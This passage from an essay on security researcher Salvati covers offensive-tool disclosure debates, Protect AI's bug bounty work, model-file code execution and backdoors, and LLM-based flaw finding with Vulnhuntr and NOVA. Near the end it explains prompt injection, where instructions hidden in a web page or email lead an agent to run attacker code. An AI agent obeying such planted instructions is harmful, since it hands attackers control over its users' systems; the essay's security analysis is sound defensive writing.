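The Croatian attack mostly supports the critics. People with apparently limited skills took a new framework off the internet and used it against a government when no antivirus engine recognised their copy. They remain unidentified, as Bejtlich might have predicted, although they had also hidden their names when registering their web addresses. However, they were already attacking Croatian targets before SILENTTRINITY came out, and they used Empire on the same day. SILENTTRINITY may have made them harder to catch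 for a while, but they would probably have attacked without it, using the tools they already had.

Defenders learned from the public code. F-Secure's *Hunting for SILENTTRINITY* describes how to recognise the framework by the IronPython components it loads into memory without a matching file on disk. Few companies have legitimate programs that use IronPython, so defenders can list those programs and investigate any other use. The same approach could help against other tools that embed IronPython, including ones that never become public.

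Turla's case partly supports both sides. The group built its own version of BYOI, so keeping SILENTTRINITY private would probably not have stopped it. But even with its resources, Turla saved some work by copying from Empire. It is also unusual in how much of its own software it still writes. According to Recorded Future, many other state groups have come to rely more on open-source and off-the-shelf software.

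CrackMapExec has the longest list of known abusers, but it also has the clearest use for defenders, who can check their own networks with it. SILENTTRINITY is harder to justify because evading monitoring was one of its main attractions. A red team can use it to test whether a client would notice a skilled intruder, but a client that fails the test may have no easy fix, as Salvati's advice on detection shows.

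Salvati does not seem to have taken a public position on the dispute. His most relevant comments are in the README for *DeathStar* (byt3bl33d3r, 2017), where he said he wanted to show how common mistakes in Active Directory could combine to give an intruder full control. He included a section on defence and left Empire's evasion features off by default, so that careless users would "get caught the second they launch" it on a modern Windows 10 computer. He hoped DeathStar would become a "Purple Team" tool, which attackers and defenders use together.

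That is close to what Bejtlich asked for. SILENTTRINITY's README has no section on defence. The detection advice in Salvati's BYOI article came out no earlier than September 2019, almost a year after the framework and several months after the attack in Croatia. In the article, he acknowledged that embedding scripting languages "undermines a lot of the progress" Microsoft had made. He suggested that Microsoft fix the problem, and continued to encourage red teams to use the technique.

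AI has recently given the critics a new argument. Patrick Fussell, who leads IBM's attack simulation team, thinks the benefits of sharing among professionals have usually outweighed the harm. But in *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*, he argues that this balance depended partly on the skill needed to turn a published technique into a working attack. The time attackers spent learning gave defenders a chance to prepare. Language models trained on published articles and code can now do much of that work, so Fussell expects testers to keep their newest methods in private groups. He admits that this would make it harder for newcomers to learn the trade, as Donaubauer did from OffensiveNim.

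## Threat research at Protect AI

Protect AI, a Seattle company, sold products for securing AI software. In 2023 it bought huntr, the bug bounty platform Adam Nygate founded, and in 2025 Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Adam Nygate*. Protect AI's founder, Ian Swanson, says in Palo Alto Networks' *Securing the AI Supply Chain* that the deal closed in July. Protect AI's products became part of Prisma AIRS, Palo Alto Networks' AI security range, two and a half months later.

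Researchers on huntr look for flaws in open-source AI software, and in early 2024 they had more than a hundred projects to choose from. Protect AI's staff checked each report, helped the project's maintainers fix the problem and, if the finding was good, published it with a CVE number, the public identifier for a known flaw. Maintainers didn't have to fix the flaws, but Dan McInerney, who led the threat research, said nearly all did. Years earlier, Salvati had used some of McInerney's code in MITMf.

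In *AI Threat Research*, a Protect AI podcast episode from around March 2024, Salvati said that he mostly checked incoming reports with McInerney and automated parts of the platform, and that both of them did original research when they had time.

He had joined the team by early February 2024, since he introduced himself as a member in an email about a flaw that became public that month. He therefore joined within about six months of the DEF CON talk. He was still there after the 2025 acquisition.

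### The FastAPI flaw

The February email was about FastAPI, a popular Python framework for building web services. Developers often use it to put AI models online, though it isn't AI software itself. Salvati had found that an attacker could make a FastAPI server stop responding by sending it a few small requests.

The cause was a badly written regular expression, a pattern that programs use to search and extract text. If a pattern can match the same characters in more than one way, the program may try every combination before it concludes that the text doesn't fit. Two options at each of 30 characters make more than a billion combinations, so a short piece of text can keep a processor busy for minutes or longer.

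FastAPI read web forms with the python-multipart library, which applied such a pattern to the line where the sender states the type of data being sent. According to GitLab's *CVE-2024-24762* (2024), the program could not handle other requests while it was stuck on that line. Running several copies of the server didn't help much, because an attacker could block each copy in turn. Services that accepted only JSON, a common format for exchanging data between programs, were safe.

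OSV's *python-multipart vulnerable to Content-Type Header ReDoS*, an entry in a database of open-source flaws, names Salvati as the original reporter and reproduces his email. He credited nicecatch2000, a huntr researcher who had reported the same weakness in another Python framework a few months earlier. Salvati found that FastAPI had it too. The flaw scored 7.5 out of 10 for severity, and the maintainers of both projects released fixed versions.

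### Ray and ShadowRay

The finding that drew the most attention to the team was in Ray, a tool for spreading AI work across many computers, and Salvati isn't credited with any part in it. Sierra Haex, an outside researcher and a friend of the team, suggested looking at Ray, and she and McInerney set aside an afternoon to do so. According to Protect AI's *ShadowRay*, they found several serious flaws in less than an hour. Haex found the worst, a remote code execution flaw that let anyone who could reach a Ray server over the network run their own code on it without a password.

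Ray's maintainers fixed most of the problems quickly but classed the reports as "informational", citing the platform's design. They had a point, because Ray exists to run its users' code on other machines. A server that runs whatever it receives may be working as intended, provided only trusted people can reach it. Protect AI disagreed, but out of respect for the maintainers it held back from issuing CVE numbers for all the flaws.

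Attackers later used these weaknesses to break into Ray servers, in a campaign that the security company Oligo discovered and named ShadowRay. Some companies had evidently left their servers open to outsiders, contrary to what the designers had assumed. The mild classification may have made this worse. Security teams tend to use severity scores and CVE numbers to decide what to fix, and Protect AI noted that many commercial scanners didn't check for the flaws it was finding in AI tools, so a company could have run a vulnerable Ray server without getting any warning.

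### The ai-exploits collection

The disagreement over Ray led Protect AI to publish ai-exploits, a free collection of tools for testing AI software. Best of AI's *protectai/ai-exploits* (2023) dates it to 16 November 2023. For many flaws, it offers both a Metasploit module, which lets a tester break into a vulnerable server to show the damage an attacker could do, and a Nuclei template, which lets a defender scan many servers for the same flaw. This pairing partly provides what critics such as Bejtlich had asked of people who publish attack tools. The collection also covers attacks in which a malicious web page makes a visitor's browser send commands to a server on the visitor's computer.

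Protect AI added tools for three more flaws at once, including the one Salvati found in FastAPI. Huntr researchers had found the other two. One, found by pinkdraconian, let an attacker take over servers running BentoML, a program for packaging and deploying models. The other, found by ozelis, let an attacker read any file on a server running Gradio, which developers use to give a model a simple web page. Those files could include passwords for the company's cloud accounts. Protect AI's *ReDoS Vulnerability in Form Data Parsing* (2024) credits the FastAPI template to McInerney, Salvati and nicecatch2000.

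By mid-2025, Salvati had submitted five of the nineteen proposed changes to ai-exploits listed in ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / protectai / ai-exploits issue stats*, more than any of the other eleven contributors. McInerney, who had also maintained the project, had submitted two. This count is the best measure of Salvati's share of the work, but it leaves out any changes the two made directly and treats a corrected typo the same as a new exploit. It therefore shows that he was one of the main contributors to ai-exploits, but not how much of the code he wrote.

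He also tried to make it easier for others to contribute. Metasploit is written in Ruby, which Salvati didn't care for. In huntr's *Developing Metasploit Python Modules the Easy Way*, he released a template that sets up everything needed to write modules in Python, with one of Haex's Ray flaws as the worked example. Modules written this way originally couldn't set their own defaults, and he says the Metasploit developers added this after he "bugged" them about it.

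Salvati's beginner's guide, *Getting Started with Docker*, had a similar purpose. Docker runs a program in a container, a package with everything the program needs, so a researcher can test an unfamiliar AI project without spending hours installing it. Salvati asked bug hunters to include their setup steps in reports, which would save time for the people checking the reports, including Salvati.

### Why opening a model file can run code

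The BentoML flaw came from pickle, Python's built-in method for saving objects to a file. Pickle was also a standard way of sharing trained models for years. A model is mostly numbers, called weights, which cannot do anything by themselves. But a pickle file also contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and these can make Python call almost any function. Ullrich (2025) said on the SANS Internet Storm Center's daily podcast that pickle files "are Python code". Python follows the instructions as it loads the file, so malicious code can run before the user has asked the model anything.

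In huntr's *A Technical Deep Dive*, Salvati discussed a different format, llamafile, which combines a language model and the program that runs it in a single file. A huntr researcher called retr0reg had found a way to hide code in parts of the file that stay the same from one model to the next. The model would still work normally, so the user would have little reason to suspect it.

Llamafile's lead developer, whom the team contacted through Mozilla, did not consider this a vulnerability. Salvati more or less agreed, writing that it was "not a vulnerability per-se" and comparing it to adding a back door to any other program, which attackers have done for decades. The practical difference is that most people know a program from a stranger may be dangerous, but they may think of a model as data.

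Other formats can be unsafe because of bugs in the software that reads them. For example, the entry count given in a file might be lower than the real number. If the loading program doesn't check the count, the extra data can overwrite other parts of the computer's memory, which may let an attacker run code. Salvati gave GGUF, a common format for language models, as an example. Huntr's *New top bounty* offered up to $3,000 for flaws in model formats but only $1,500 for those in pickle files, probably because the danger of pickle was already well known.

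Users can avoid most of the risk by choosing formats that store only weights, such as Safetensors. Unit 42 explains that PyTorch, one of the main libraries for building models, now loads only weights by default and restricts the functions a file may call if a user turns pickle loading on. Programs that use the newer formats can still have ordinary security flaws, Unit 42 adds. An unfamiliar file is safer to open on an isolated machine or in a container, without passwords or access to the company network. For a llamafile, it also makes sense to download from the original publisher and compare the file's checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents.

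### How Vulnhuntr found flaws

Salvati and McInerney then used AI to look for flaws in the same kind of software. On 19 October 2024, they presented Vulnhuntr, a free tool, at No Hat, a security conference in Italy. Claburn's *Open source LLM tool primed to sniff out Python zero-days* reported that McInerney had developed it with Salvati, and SourcePulse's *vulnhuntr by protectai* also credits both men. McInerney did nearly all the talking to the press, so it is unclear who wrote which parts.

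A large language model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, and it gets worse at finding flaws if much of that text is irrelevant. Giving it a whole project therefore doesn't work well. Vulnhuntr supplied the code piece by piece:

1. It picked out the files that seemed to handle input from users over the network.
2. The model, usually Anthropic's Claude, read one of these files and listed the types of flaw it might contain.
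3. For each suspected type, Vulnhuntr gave the model a separate set of instructions written for that type alone.
4. The model followed the user's input through the code. When the input passed into a function it had not seen, it requested that function, and Vulnhuntr found the code and supplied it.
5. This continued until the model had the whole path from the user's input to the server's output. It then explained the flaw, wrote a sample attack and rated its own confidence from 1 to 10.

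The tool covered seven types of flaw, including remote code execution and flaws that let an attacker read or overwrite files on the server. In one sample report, the model flagged a program that used unchecked text from the user to choose which of its own components to start. A conventional scanner can flag a function known to be risky, but it is much less likely to trace input through several files and detect a dangerous combination.

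Dave Aitel, a veteran security researcher, called the talk his favourite of the conference so far. According to his summary in *Hacking the Edges of Knowledge* (Aitel, 2024), the speakers had also tried training a model on examples of known flaws, but it raised too many false alarms. They stressed wording the instructions carefully, but Aitel doubted this lesson because in his experience wording mattered less as models got better.

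McInerney said that Vulnhuntr had found more than a dozen zero-days, or flaws unknown to a program's developers, in well-known AI projects such as ComfyUI, FastChat and Ragflow. Ragflow was the only project he knew of that had fixed its flaw by then. A typical scan of one or two files cost less than 50 cents. The tool worked only on Python, and its answers could vary between runs, so users might have to run it more than once.

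More importantly, Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois who had published research on AI agents and zero-days, pointed out that Protect AI had not measured how often Vulnhuntr was wrong or compared it with existing tools. Without an error rate, it was unclear how many false reports Vulnhuntr had produced alongside the dozen real flaws.

McInerney also believed that these were the first zero-days AI had found in real public projects. He dismissed earlier academic work, including a paper by Kang, because it had tested AI on known flaws. Kang replied that this was standard practice in security research. Ten days after the conference, Karger (2024) wrote in *Autonomous Discovery of Critical Zero-Days* that a tool from a competing company, ZeroPath, had been finding zero-days since July. McInerney later said in Help Net Security's *Vulnhuntr* that his team had disclosed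 its findings "well before" Google's Big Sleep, but Google announced Big Sleep's first real-world discovery only thirteen days after the No Hat talk.

### From Vulnhuntr to NOVA

By spring 2026, Vulnhuntr's code had not changed for about a year. Palo Alto Networks, which by then owned Protect AI, had built a much larger system called NOVA. Unit 42's *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst* reported 14,090 confirmed flaws in two months, only 85 of which matched existing public records.

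| | Vulnhuntr (2024) | NOVA (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | Python | Go, JavaScript, PHP, C, Java, Python and others |
| Models | One at a time, usually Claude | Several, with different jobs |
| Flaws sought | Seven fixed types | Many types, with no fixed list |
| Check on findings | The model's own confidence score | Automatic test of a working attack, then human review |
| Reported result | More than a dozen flaws | 14,090 flaws in 3,915 projects |

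Both systems trace a path from outside input to a dangerous operation. NOVA's biggest improvement is a final check that runs each sample attack in a clean environment and accepts the flaw only if the attack works. This largely answers the kind of objection Kang had raised. Using several models also helped. In a test on 14 projects, the most productive model found 235 flaws, including 185 that no other model found.

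More than half of the findings came from 82 large projects, about 2% of those scanned. Unit 42 rated around 40% of all findings as high or critical under the newest scoring system, but 29% under the previous one. Palo Alto Networks sells a service that blocks attacks on flaws before a fix is available, so it benefits if customers believe that AI is about to uncover huge numbers of flaws.

NOVA probably doesn't descend from Vulnhuntr. Unit 42 traces it to its own AI-assisted research from 2024 and doesn't mention Vulnhuntr or Salvati. Vulnhuntr's general approach has held up well, though. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes how a researcher reproduced some of the most publicised AI discoveries with commercially available models, and credits the software that organises the models' work. The researcher also used GLM 5.1, a model anyone can download, to find new flaws.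 Vulnhuntr had never worked properly with such models because they couldn't keep to the answer format it needed. Aitel was therefore partly right too, as better models removed one of the problems Salvati and McInerney had to work around.

### Which attacks matter more?

In its article on ShadowRay, Protect AI complained that research on tricking models into misclassifying images drew attention away from flaws in AI infrastructure, which it considered a more immediate threat. The README for its *AI Exploits* collection also called attacks on AI infrastructure tools "far more impactful and practical" than malicious inputs to chatbots.

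The Ray, BentoML and Gradio flaws partly support this. Each could give an attacker control of a server or access to its secrets, often without a password, while a misclassified image usually produces only a wrong answer. On the podcast, McInerney told companies worried about chatbots that "you're not going to get your network hacked through your LLM". He expected attackers to target the ordinary web software around the model.

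Protect AI had a commercial interest in this view because it sold a scanner for model files and ran a database of flaws in AI tools. But it also sold Recon, which tests how language models respond to attacks, so it could profit from concern about either kind of risk.

The best counter-argument is that AI systems have changed since McInerney spoke. NVIDIA's *Kai Greshake* introduces an article by Greshake, a former penetration tester, on the risks of AI applications that write code, make decisions and act on their own. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that such an agent reads. If the agent follows them and is allowed to run code, the attacker gets much the same result as from the Ray flaw, even if every server is up to date. In mbgsec's *First Public Confirmation of Threat Actors Targeting AI Systems* (2026), a red team member wrote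 that they had been able to compromise, within hours, every AI system they had examined. Red teams have reasons to advertise success, but this account is much less reassuring than what McInerney said.

Protect AI had also chosen an easy comparison in image classification. ShadowRay is good evidence that criminals will exploit neglected AI servers, but it offers little evidence about how dangerous prompt injection becomes once a model can take actions. A company that uses agents has to update its servers and limit what the agents can do.

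### What Salvati has said himself

Salvati's public comments on AI risk are mostly about software security, and he made nearly all of them on the 2024 podcast. He was more cautious than McInerney about language models. When McInerney said nobody would hack a network through one, Salvati added, "Unless you really messed up somewhere."

His main concern was the supply chain, the models and software a company takes from others. A company can keep a list of what it runs and restrict what its machines connect to, but it cannot control whether someone has tampered with a component before it arrives. Otherwise he saw "the same old problems" that security teams had faced for 20 years, such as not knowing what was installed on their own laptops. He thought AI was different because people were adopting it so widely and companies intended to expose many of these systems to the public.

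He also argued that testing AI software doesn't require a background in machine learning. He estimated that 99% of the targets on huntr were ordinary web applications and network services, so a tester with standard skills could start straight away. He thought the mistaken belief that testers needed machine-learning expertise was one reason the security community had shown so little interest. He also encouraged machine-learning engineers to talk to their security colleagues and take a class in secure coding.

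Salvati expected the stakes to rise as people connected AI to physical equipment. His example, a surgical robot, made the others laugh. He said it was "totally gonna happen" and guessed it would take five or six years.
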